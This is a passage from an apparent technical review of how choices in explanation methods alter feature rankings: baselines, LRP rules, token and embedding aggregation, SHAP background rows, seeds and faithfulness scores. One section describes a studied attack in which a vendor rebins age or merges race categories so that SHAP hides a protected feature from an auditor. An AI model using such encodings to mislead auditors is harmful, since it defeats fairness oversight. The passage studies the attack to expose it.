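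Kowsar and colleagues conclude that averaging over noise is counterproductive for transformers. However, they tested SmoothGrad at only one setting, 25 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.15, so the setting may be at fault rather than the method. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* also shows SmoothGrad doing better on ImageNet, where its insertion score on ViT-Base was 0.41, against 0.26 for the plain gradient. Its low overall rank comes from the medical images, where it ranked below the plain gradient in all five groups. The settings for a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are also unclear. The main text gives 50 steps and 25 copies, while the supplement gives 25 steps and 5 copies, a tenfold difference in computation.

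Patch size may matter less when it affects only how an explainer learns. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce heatmaps directly by hiding square regions of the image during training. The trained network rates individual pixels, and the size of the hidden regions had little effect on its average faithfulness scores. Individual heatmaps may have changed more than these averages show.

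### Propagation rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no noise or patches. It starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share, its relevance, among the neurons that fed it. A propagation rule determines how to divide it, and the user can choose a different rule for each layer. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, use the γ-rule:

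$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{a_j\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_i$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $i$ in the next layer, and $w_{ij}^+$ equals $w_{ij}$ if that weight is positive and 0 otherwise. At $\gamma = 0$, neurons receive relevance in proportion to their contributions, positive or negative. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions and gives a smoother heatmap. Software adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator so that scores do not become extremely large when contributions nearly cancel. The ε-rule uses $\gamma = 0$ and a noticeable $\varepsilon$, which absorbs some of the relevance.

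A network with two hidden neurons shows how much the choice of propagation rule can change the attributions. Let $f = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - 2x_2) + \max(0,\ 2x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the neurons output 1 and 2, so $f = 3$.

| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 3 | 0 |
| $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Positive contributions only | 1 | 2 |

Near this input the function equals $3x_1$, so a small change in $x_2$ has no effect. The positive-only rule still ranks $x_2$ first, because it includes $x_2$'s positive contribution to the second neuron but leaves out its negative contribution to the first.

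All four rows add up to 3. LRP users call this property conservation, and like completeness in Integrated Gradients, it doesn't help the user choose a version. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found the same on photographs. It applied several rules to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and all of them conserved the output to within rounding error. It then blurred all but the 10% most relevant pixels. VGG-16 still predicted the same class for 41% of the photographs under a rule with fixed weights, and for 47% under one whose weights vary with the neurons' values. Normalising those values differently raised the share to 53%.

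Another common family, the αβ-rules, divides positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The sign convention for $\beta$ also varies between papers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$, while *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the same rule is written as $(\alpha, \beta) = (2, 1)$ in the first convention and $(2, -1)$ in the second.

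Advice on which rule to use in which layer is based largely on experience. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the ε-rule works well for text, while the γ- and αβ-rules suit convolutional layers better. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, describe a common scheme for VGG-16, with the plain rule in the upper layers and the ε-rule in the middle ones. They point out that nobody has rigorously validated this scheme and instead search for the rule values automatically.

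Transformers add another choice, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. An explainer can treat the attention weights as fixed and propagate relevance only through the values they multiply, or it can propagate relevance through the weights as well. In Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, the first option kept 0.82 of the relevance and the second only 0.29, but the second located objects better on the transformer ViT-B. The choice therefore depends on whether the user wants scores that add up to the prediction or heatmaps that find the object.

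Transformers also receive each patch's position, which most rules leave out. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds a rule for it. Heatmaps of the positional relevance alone covered whole snakes, birds and sharks, while the usual rules picked out a few patches. The two kinds of heatmap performed about equally well in tests that remove pixels.

Some of these choices happen by accident. Nishankar and colleagues found that if the software misses the special rule for normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, the relevance behind such a layer can sum to exactly zero. The program reports no error, and the heatmap may still highlight the right object. Their software therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if one lacks its rule.

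## Defining features and combining their scores

Before an explainer runs, someone has to decide what counts as a feature. Afterwards, software often has to combine scores, because many methods return too many to read easily, such as one for each colour channel of each pixel. Either step can change the ranking of features, even if the explanation method stays the same.

### Pixels, segments, tokens and sentences

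A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels. Removing one rarely changes a prediction, because its neighbours carry almost the same information. Many explainers therefore group similar neighbouring pixels into segments and score each segment.

In the earlier example, $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, occlusion gave $x_3$ a score of 0.4 and the other two features 0. If the user treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one feature and removes them together, the output falls from 1.4 to 0.4, so the pair scores 1 and ranks first. But a group gets only one score, so if a segment covers a dog's ear and some grass, the user cannot tell which of the two mattered. The number of segments is also a setting, and LIME's insertion scores varied widely with it in Bansal and colleagues' study.

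Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's internal vectors into one part per input token and follows these parts through the network. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieus is", the surname consists of the tokens "Dar", "rie" and "ux", which score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, or 6.05 in total. When Hong and colleagues treated the surname as one unit from the start, it scored only 4.12. The scores for the whole prompt add up to just over 22 either way, so the difference went to the other words. This is probably because DePass divides each neuron's output with a softmax, which gives every part a positive share, so a word split into three tokens gets three shares.

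*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that most methods have no standard way to combine the scores of several tokens, while the Shapley value can treat a group of tokens as a single player. The group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2 x_3 + 0.2\,x_3$ with a baseline of zeros, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two tokens of one word and $x_3$ is another word. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the first word's tokens score $1/3$ each, or 0.67 in total, and $x_3$ scores 0.53. With the two tokens as one player, the first word scores 0.5 and $x_3$ scores 0.7, so the ranking of the two words reverses.

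In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared tokens with whole sentences as features, using four text classifiers on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They ran SHAP ten times on each input and measured how closely the top quarter of the ranked features agreed between runs. When SHAP removed whole sentences, agreement was higher for sentences than for tokens in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. When they instead added up token scores to score each sentence, sentences were often less stable than tokens. Short lists also make agreement easier. A review with eight sentences has only two in its top quarter, while a review with 200 tokens has 50.

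Sentences also keep the context. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) gives the example of a review in which "worst" matters. Only the full sentence shows that the writer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay. The paper suggests using words for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend on each other. There is little evidence that people benefit. Zafar and colleagues asked people to label texts with a tenth of the text highlighted. They labelled film reviews correctly 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On Wikipedia articles, highlighted sentences did best, but the differences were not statistically significant.

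### Encodings of age and race

Even in a table, someone has chosen the form of each feature. Age can be a number or a range, and race can have many categories or two. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested such choices on two sets of census records from Virginia. They used the first, with 46,144 people and eight features, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the second, with 25,524 people and 16 features, to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

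They first changed the encoding and trained a new classifier each time. Age became more important as the number of bins grew. With five or ten bins, its rank moved by up to 20 places for some people compared with unbinned age, and where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. A shift of 20 places is possible with eight features only because they also used one-hot encoding, which turns each category of a feature into its own yes-or-no column, and SHAP scores the columns separately. A non-smoker can then get one score for "smoker = no" being true and another for "smoker = yes" being false. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores for such columns to get the total for race.

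Reducing race to one category against all the rest lowered its average score in every case tested. With "Asian" against the rest, race was the top feature for far fewer people, but among those people its average score was higher than with the original categories. The classifier changed along with the encoding in these tests, so they do not isolate the effect of the explainer.

In this attack, a vendor wants to use a protected feature such as age without an auditor noticing, so it keeps the trained model and changes only the form in which the explainer receives the data. For one person in the income data, age ranked first with a score of 0.99. After the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal-width bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, age fell to fifth with a score of 0.37.

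In a linear model, binning a feature can change its contribution. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.05 for each year of age, the average applicant is 45, and Ann is 30. Age contributes −0.75 to her score. If the vendor uses two bins, under 50 with a median of 40 and 50 or over with a median of 60, the explainer uses 40 as Ann's age. If three quarters of applicants are under 50, the average is still 45, and age now contributes −0.25, which is correct for a 40-year-old but not for Ann. Another feature with a score of −0.5 would move from second place to first.

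To find the most effective bins, Hwang and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which boundaries to try next. Over 300 rounds, it usually found bins that pushed age further down the ranking than equal-width bins did. The search also had to keep fidelity, the share of people whose scores still add up to the original yes-or-no prediction, at least as high as with equal-width bins. Fidelity was between 89% and 95% on the income data and between 94% and 97% on the insurance data. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data, with a fidelity of 98%.

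These fidelity figures are less reassuring than they look, because the test only registers changes that alter the decision. Ann's score moves by 0.5, but the explanation still passes unless the change takes her across the decision threshold. The paper also describes the attack inconsistently. In its experimental setup the model stays fixed, but in its formal definition the model is trained on the transformed data. If the definition is right, part of the effect comes from a different model. The single-person example and the arithmetic above do not depend on which version is right. An auditor who had the original ages could rerun SHAP on them, but in this scenario the vendor supplies only processed data.

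### From embedding dimensions to a token

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Gradient methods return a score for every dimension, and the user needs one per token. Suppose an explainer returns three scores for each of two tokens:

| Rule | Token A: (3, −3, 0.1) | Token B: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 1.5 | B |
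| Mean | 0.03 | 0.5 | B |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 6.1 | 1.5 | A |
| L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | 4.24 | 0.87 | A |

The two norms can also give different rankings. The L1 norm is larger for (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) than for (3, 0, 0), at 4.5 versus 3, but the L2 norm is smaller, at 2.6 versus 3.

The right rule depends on what the numbers represent. If they are contributions from Integrated Gradients, A's 3 and −3 cancel, and the token's net effect on the output is 0.1. Summing the contributions preserves completeness, while taking a norm loses it and hides whether the token counted for or against the prediction.

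If the numbers are plain gradients $g$, adding them makes little sense. For a token with embedding $e$ of $d$ dimensions, the common options are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_k, \qquad \text{dot product} = \sum_k e_k g_k, \qquad \text{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$$

The mean of the gradient is proportional to the change in the output when every embedding dimension rises by the same tiny amount, but raising them all equally has no particular meaning in language. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding, known as Gradient×Input, is the output's rate of change as the embedding is scaled up or down. The L2 norm of the gradient is the output's fastest rate of change in any direction.

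Recent papers on language models combine scores in different ways. *ABLE* (2026) uses the signed dot product by default, while *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses L1 norms of gradients for one of its comparison methods. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the L1 norm for plain gradients and the L2 norm for Gradient×Input, so any difference between the two methods' results is partly due to the different norms.

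Some newer methods merge several kinds of score at once. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, multiply a measure of attention flow by

$$0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i$$

where $S_i$ measures the curvature of the model's output around token $i$ and $I_i$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. The equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because the two quantities have different units. If $S$ varies between 0 and 10 across the tokens and $I$ between 0 and 0.1, $S$ almost entirely decides the sum. The final score is never negative, so it cannot show that a token made the prediction less likely.

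### Planted shortcuts and translated sentences

To find out which rule works best, researchers need cases where they know what the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create such cases by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add new tokens to the vocabulary, insert them into copies of real texts and set the label based only on those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In another, that token affects the label only if a second token is also present, and in a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. The modified datasets are 20% larger than the originals.

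The researchers then check that the model has learned the rule. Models trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing the shortcut, while models trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore matter most to the models trained on the mixed data, so a good explainer should rank them highest. Precision is the share of the top one or two places that planted tokens fill.

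Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Precision was between 0.87 and 1.0 when they reduced the gradient with either norm, and between 0.34 and 0.46 when they used the mean. On average, to find all the planted tokens in a dataset of toxic comments, a user reading down the list would have had to read the first one or two places with a norm and the first 43 to 74 with the mean.

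The results were different for the older LSTM architecture. On the toxic comments, the mean beat the L2 norm for two of the three shortcuts, for example by 0.59 to 0.37 for the single-token shortcut. Gradient×Input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision on the same task in BERT was only 0.29 to 0.59. All these results come from one training run per model. The task also favours unsigned scores, because it requires finding the decisive tokens but not identifying which class they support.

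In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compare explanations of the same example in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They match the words that translate each other and compute the Spearman correlation between their scores. The models they explain judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For Gradient×Input, the correlation was 0.06 when each word's scores were combined by taking the mean over dimensions and 0.72 when they were combined with the L2 norm. For plain gradients, it was 0.57 with either rule, because the software had already taken absolute values, which makes the mean equivalent to an L1 norm.

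A high correlation does not prove that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. One method scores words by a layer's activations, regardless of which output it is explaining, yet with the L2 norm it reached a correlation of 0.70, close to the best result. Unsigned scores may agree across languages because some kinds of word always have large vectors. When Zaman and Belinkov deleted the top-ranked words and measured the drop in the prediction, the mean and the L2 norm were almost level for Gradient×Input, at 0.29 and 0.31. They attribute the small gap to the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. The L2 norm also matched human highlights much better than the mean did (0.65 against 0.40), but that measures whether an explanation looks reasonable to people.

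The preference for norms does not carry over to every newer model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested explanations of why a model prefers a singular or plural verb, where the subject of the sentence should rank high. The table shows how often the two top-ranked tokens included part of the subject:

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient×Input | Random scores |
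|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

On the Llama model, the norm was barely better than chance, even though the researchers tried both L1 and squared L2 norms and reported the better one. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation reached 0.88 on the same model, so the model did contain information that the norm missed. The L2 norm's success on BERT is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a current language model.

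### From tokens to words

The next step is to combine the scores of the tokens in each word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up their SHAP values, which preserves the total. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the largest value. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score a sentence. In the "Darrieus" example, the scores of the surname's three tokens have a sum of 6.05, a maximum of 2.69 and a mean of 2.02. The single-token word "mother" scores 2.09, so it ranks below the surname under the first two rules and above it under the mean. Summing favours words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces, and averaging lowers a word's score when only one of its pieces scores highly.

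Answers can also have several tokens, each with its own set of attribution scores for the input tokens. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) sums these scores instead of averaging them, to capture each input token's total influence. This choice cannot change how input tokens rank within one answer, because averaging divides every input token's total by the same number. It matters only when comparing scores between answers of different lengths.

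### Colour channels, rescaling and clipping

Colour images raise the same problem as embeddings, with three channels instead of hundreds of dimensions. If one pixel has channel scores of (0.4, −0.4, 0) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), their scores sum to 0 and 0.3. If the software takes absolute values before adding, the totals are 0.8 and 0.3, which reverses the pixels' ranking. Taking the absolute value after adding leaves the first pixel at 0, so the order of the two operations also matters.

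Taking absolute values also stops noise from cancelling out. If the scores in a patch of sky fluctuate randomly around 0, their signed sum stays close to 0, but the sum of their absolute values grows with the size of the patch. A large, noisy segment can then outrank a small object.

Dividing the scores by the largest absolute value leaves their order unchanged. Other ways of normalising are riskier. Rescaling the scores −2, 0 and 2 to a range of 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so a feature that had no effect looks half as important as the top one, and a feature that counted against the prediction looks irrelevant. Dividing by the sum is unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The scores (3, −2.9) become (30, −29), but the almost identical scores (2.9, −3) become (−29, 30), which reverses both signs.

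Clipping sets every score above a limit to that limit, so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest of the heatmap look blank. With a limit at the 99th percentile, about 500 pixels of a 224-by-224 image share the top score. This is harmless for viewing, but anyone who later selects the ten most important pixels will get an arbitrary ten of those 500.

### From single cases to a global ranking

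Users often combine explanations of many cases to learn what a model relies on in general. Suppose a dataset has 100 cases. Feature A scores +2 in half of them and −2 in the other half, feature B always scores +0.5, and feature C scores +10 in one case and 0 in the rest.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |

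Each rule ranks a different feature first. The mean shows which way a feature pushes predictions overall, the mean absolute value shows how much it moves them on average, and the maximum identifies features that rarely matter but have a large effect when they do.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) deals with the same choices for the internal parts of a language model. It adds up one part's influence on another over the training data, and also computes an unsigned version because positive and negative influences may cancel. It then divides by how much the source part mattered across the whole dataset, which gives roughly the source part's influence per occurrence. In the table, dividing C's total of 10 by its single occurrence would raise its score from 0.1 to 10.

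A single ranking can still hide a pattern that affects only some cases. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore group the explanations before summarising them. For each text, they record the largest absolute score of each word or fragment in the vocabulary, keep the top five, and scale the result to unit length so that texts with large scores do not dominate. Then they cluster the texts.

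Ebert and colleagues applied this to 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. In the largest cluster, with 71% of the reviews, the top terms were words such as "terrible" and "boring". In another, with 5%, they were almost all digits, because 98% of its reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10" that gave the label away. This cluster contained half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the others had at most one digit among their top five terms, so keeping only five terms per review may have caused the clustering to miss some of them. These results used the L2 norm of the gradient, and the same procedure performed poorly with Integrated Gradients.

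## Random seeds and computing budgets

Two people who use the same baseline, features and rule for combining scores can still get different rankings, because most explainers draw random numbers. A random seed fixes these draws, so the same seed should give the same explanation. The computing budget limits how often the explainer can query the model, and a small budget makes the scores depend more on the draws.

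### The cost of an exact answer

An exact Shapley explanation needs a value for every feature subset, and computing each value marginally takes one model evaluation per background row. ModelOriented (2025), which maintains the R package kernelshap, puts the total at $(2^d - 2)N$ evaluations for $d$ features and $N$ background rows. With 100 rows, this is about 100,000 evaluations for 10 features, 105 million for 20 and 107 billion for 30. Explaining a single case with a model that processes a million rows per second would take under two minutes for 20 features but about 30 hours for 30. ModelOriented advises against exact calculation for more than ten features.

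An explainer can compute scores for some models without sampling. For example, the polynomial-time result of Marzouk and colleagues for marginal scores also covers regression models built from many trees. For a neural network with dozens of inputs, the explainer usually has to sample.

### Sampling subsets, rows and perturbations

LIME draws its perturbations at random and can require a very large number of them when the kernel is narrow. KernelSHAP samples background rows, and it also samples feature subsets if the budget does not cover them all.

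*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes how KernelSHAP chooses subsets of features layer by layer. Layer 1 contains the subsets with one feature known or one feature unknown, layer 2 those with two known or two unknown, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, KernelSHAP evaluates all 30 subsets in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 at random from the 32,526 that remain. When Kelodjou and colleagues explained one record three times with identical settings, keeping four features each time, the selected features differed between runs.

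Default budgets vary widely. The documentation of SHAP, the main Python package, gives a default of $2d + 2048$ samples. Captum's *KernelShap*, a version for PyTorch models, defaults to 25, which is too few to cover every subset in layer 1 when there are 15 features.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that the typical error of sampled KernelSHAP falls with the square root of the number of subsets, as it does when an explainer samples feature orders. They also prove that the permutation version of SHAP is exact after a single random order and its reverse if no more than two features interact at a time. Each feature in an interacting pair comes before the other in one of these orders and after it in the other, so the average divides their joint effect equally. This result assumes a fixed value function, so it does not remove the error from sampling background rows.

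### Ten, a hundred or a thousand rows

The product $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(4, 3)$ shows the effect of the background rows alone, since it has only one interaction. Suppose half of the population has the values $(2, 0)$ and the other half has $(0, 2)$. As baselines, these give the attributions $(3, 9)$ and $(10, 2)$ respectively. Their average is $(6.5, 5.5)$, so feature 1 has the larger average attribution.

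If a random background contains a share $q$ of rows with the values $(2, 0)$, the scores are

$$\phi_1 = 10 - 7q, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + 7q$$

Feature 2 leads whenever $q$ is above $4/7$, or about 57%.

| Background rows | Standard error of each score | Feature 2 comes first | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 38% of runs | 47% of pairs |
| 100 | 0.35 | 7% of runs | 12% of pairs |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | Almost never | Almost never |

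The number of rows needed depends on how close the scores are. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two features and $s$ the standard deviation of that gap from one background row to another. To keep the chance of the wrong order at about 5%, the user needs roughly

$$K = \left(\frac{1.64\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

rows. Here $s = 7$ and $\Delta = 1$, which gives about 130. If the gap were 0.1, the user would need about 13,000, and if the two features were exactly tied, no number of rows would settle their order.

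Users who have already run an explainer several times can average the results. Because Shapley values are linear, the average of five exact explanations with 100 rows each equals the exact explanation with all 500 rows.

### Five seeds on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues measured such disagreements on real data in their 2026 study of explanation multiplicity, their term for different explanations of the same decision. They used two datasets on credit, one on diabetes and one on income from census records. On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. The main experiments used 100 background rows and five seeds, which gives ten pairs of runs for each person.

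One seed controlled model training and another controlled the explainer. The researchers could therefore keep one trained model and rerun SHAP, or keep the explainer's seed and retrain the model. Three of the datasets have at most ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every subset of features, and only the background rows changed between explainer runs. German Credit has 16 features, so the budget covered 1,024 of 65,536 subsets.

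For FT-Transformer with randomly chosen rows, the top feature changed as follows while the model stayed the same:

| Dataset | Training rows | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 790 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 313 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The last row of the table is close to the product example with only ten background rows. The Give Me Some Credit dataset records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments. For two thirds of the people tested, the main reason given for the prediction depended on the random seed.

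On the two large datasets, census income and Give Me Some Credit, rerunning the explainer caused more disagreement than retraining the model. On the smaller German Credit and Diabetes datasets, retraining generally caused more, though not for every type of model. Several different models may fit a small training set equally well, but four datasets are too few to show that dataset size explains the difference. Users can reduce disagreement caused by the explainer with more computation. If retraining causes the disagreement, the models may actually rely on different features, and a more precise explainer would only show this more clearly.

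A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the applicant's savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth in importance, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs.

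Changing the value function did not remove the problem either. For FT-Transformer on Diabetes, the top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs with conditional scores and 7.1% with marginal scores. The two methods also used different sampling budgets, so the comparison does not show that conditioning makes explanations more stable. On a dataset on irregular heartbeats with 278 features, where both the rows and the subsets varied, the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs.

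### When L2 distance hides a new leader

Many studies measure stability with the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of scores. This measures how much the scores change, but not whether the ranking of features changes. The explanations $(0.051, 0.049)$ and $(0.049, 0.051)$ are only 0.003 apart, but a different feature ranks first in each.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs for FT-Transformer with 100 random rows. But no pair's L2 distance exceeded Hwang and colleagues' reference level, the typical distance between two explanations that divide a total score of 0.4 among the features partly at random.

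That zero overstates the contrast. By their formula, the lowest reference level for ten features is about 0.125. If the absolute scores in two explanations add up to only 0.05 each, the distance between them cannot exceed 0.1, even if they have no important feature in common. Only 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind, so many predictions, and probably their scores, are small. For rankings, however, any change in the top three counted as exceeding the reference level. The L2 result is therefore partly due to a lenient threshold, but a user who reported only L2 distance would still have missed the changes in the top three.

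### Larger backgrounds and steadier ones

Yuan, Liu and colleagues tested the common advice to use 100 random rows as background data in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022). They trained a neural network on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die, and explained 13,476 admissions with SHAP's method for neural networks. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different backgrounds. The variance of the scores, summed over the 21 variables, fell about thirteenfold from the smallest size to the largest, slightly more than the tenfold drop the square-root rule predicts.

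Rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute score over all patients, divided each ranking into quarters and measured how consistently each quarter contained the same variables. The average Jaccard overlap rose from 0.87 to 0.92. With 1,000 rows, the overlap was 0.94 in the top quarter and 0.99 in the bottom quarter, but 0.86 and 0.91 in the middle two. They conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the rest. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a variable can leave a middle quarter by moving up or down, but can leave an end quarter in only one direction.

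They recommend the largest background the user's computing budget allows, or even the whole training set. Computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, so users can estimate how much 1,000 rows would need from a trial with 100. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. Users should also check how many rows the software keeps. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the package only began logging a message about reducing the background data in May 2026.

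K-means backgrounds vary less between runs than random rows, but their explanations can be further from the full-data result. In the product example, suppose 60% of the population has the values $(2, 0)$ and 40% has $(0, 2)$, so that the correct scores are 5.8 and 6.2 and feature 2 ranks first. K-means with two clusters finds both groups exactly, but the permutation version of SHAP then gives the two centres equal weight. It therefore returns 6.5 and 5.5 in every run, which ranks feature 1 first. A random sample of 100 rows would produce this wrong ranking in only about 30% of runs, although its scores would vary more between runs.

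Hwang and colleagues also tested a method that selects real rows to represent the whole dataset as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different top features from 42.9% to 32.0%, but the share rose slightly on the two smaller datasets in the table.

### Fixing the subsets and the seed

Kelodjou and colleagues' version, ST-SHAP, fills the layers strictly in order to remove randomness from the choice of subsets. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it evaluates all 910 subsets in layer 3 as well as those in layers 1 and 2, and draws only the last 50 at random from layer 4. A budget of 30, 240 or 1,150 ends exactly at a complete layer, so every run uses the same subsets. At such budgets, the selected features were identical in all 20 runs. However, completing layers takes far more subsets when there are more features. With 57 features, the first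 three layers contain 61,826 subsets.

Stopping after layer 1 takes the least computation, since it needs only $2d$ subsets. Kelodjou and colleagues describe the resulting rankings as almost the same as the exact ones, but the agreement varies in their results. For a random forest on credit-card data, the average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.64, which means about 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order.

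Stopping at layer 1 can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. For example, the model $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ ignores a fourth feature. With an input of all ones and a baseline of zeros, the exact scores are $1/3$ for each of the first three features and 0 for the fourth. With layer 1 alone, Kelodjou and colleagues' formula gives 0.375 to each of the first three and −0.125 to the fourth, and ST-SHAP would return these wrong scores in every run.

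Setting a seed is simpler, but it may not make the results reproducible. SHAP's documentation lists a seed for KernelSHAP "for reproducibility", but Hwang and colleagues report that it does not control all of the randomness when KernelSHAP samples only some of the subsets. In September 2025, ModelOriented fixed a similar fault in its own package, where the seed had not controlled the random choice of background rows. Running the explainer twice with the same seed is a quick way to check. Even a working seed only repeats one random draw. In the product example with ten rows, 38% of seeds put feature 2 first, and each of those seeds will give that ranking on every run.

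### What extra samples leave unsettled

Some software estimates its own sampling error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) describes how the R package shapr evaluates subsets in batches until the scores meet a convergence criterion. shapr estimates the error by resampling the subsets it has already evaluated and recalculating the scores. ModelOriented's package also reports standard errors and stops once they are small enough.

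Such standard errors account for the choice of subsets but not the choice of background rows. Until July 2025, kernelshap reported a standard error of 0 whenever it evaluated every subset, even if it had picked the background rows at random. In the product example, it would have reported an error of 0 for an explanation with a 38% chance of ranking the wrong feature first.

Using more background rows does not correct errors from sampling feature subsets either. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows of Diabetes as the background, the disagreement between runs almost disappeared, because KernelSHAP was also evaluating every subset. With all 790 training rows of German Credit, the top three features still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs for the two neural networks under most ways of choosing rows. KernelSHAP was still sampling subsets there, so only evaluating more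 of them could bring the runs closer together.

Neither kind of sampling corrects a badly chosen comparison. If the user in the product example wants to know how the input differs from the group with the values $(2, 0)$, the answer is 3 and 9. Sampling a million rows from the mixed population will instead give precise estimates of 6.5 and 5.5.

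## Judging and tuning explainers with faithfulness scores

To choose a baseline, kernel width or propagation rule, which extra computation cannot settle, users could try several options and keep the one whose explanations score best. The usual score measures faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. Researchers cannot observe this directly in a neural network, so they alter the features that an explanation ranks highly and measure how the model's output changes.

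### Deletion and insertion, step by step

The deletion test replaces features with some uninformative value, one after another from the highest attribution score to the lowest. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. Both add up the model's outputs over the steps, so for $d$ features the scores are

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f(\text{top } k \text{ replaced}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f(\text{all but the top } k \text{ replaced})$$

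A good explanation should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For images, each step usually replaces a batch of pixels.

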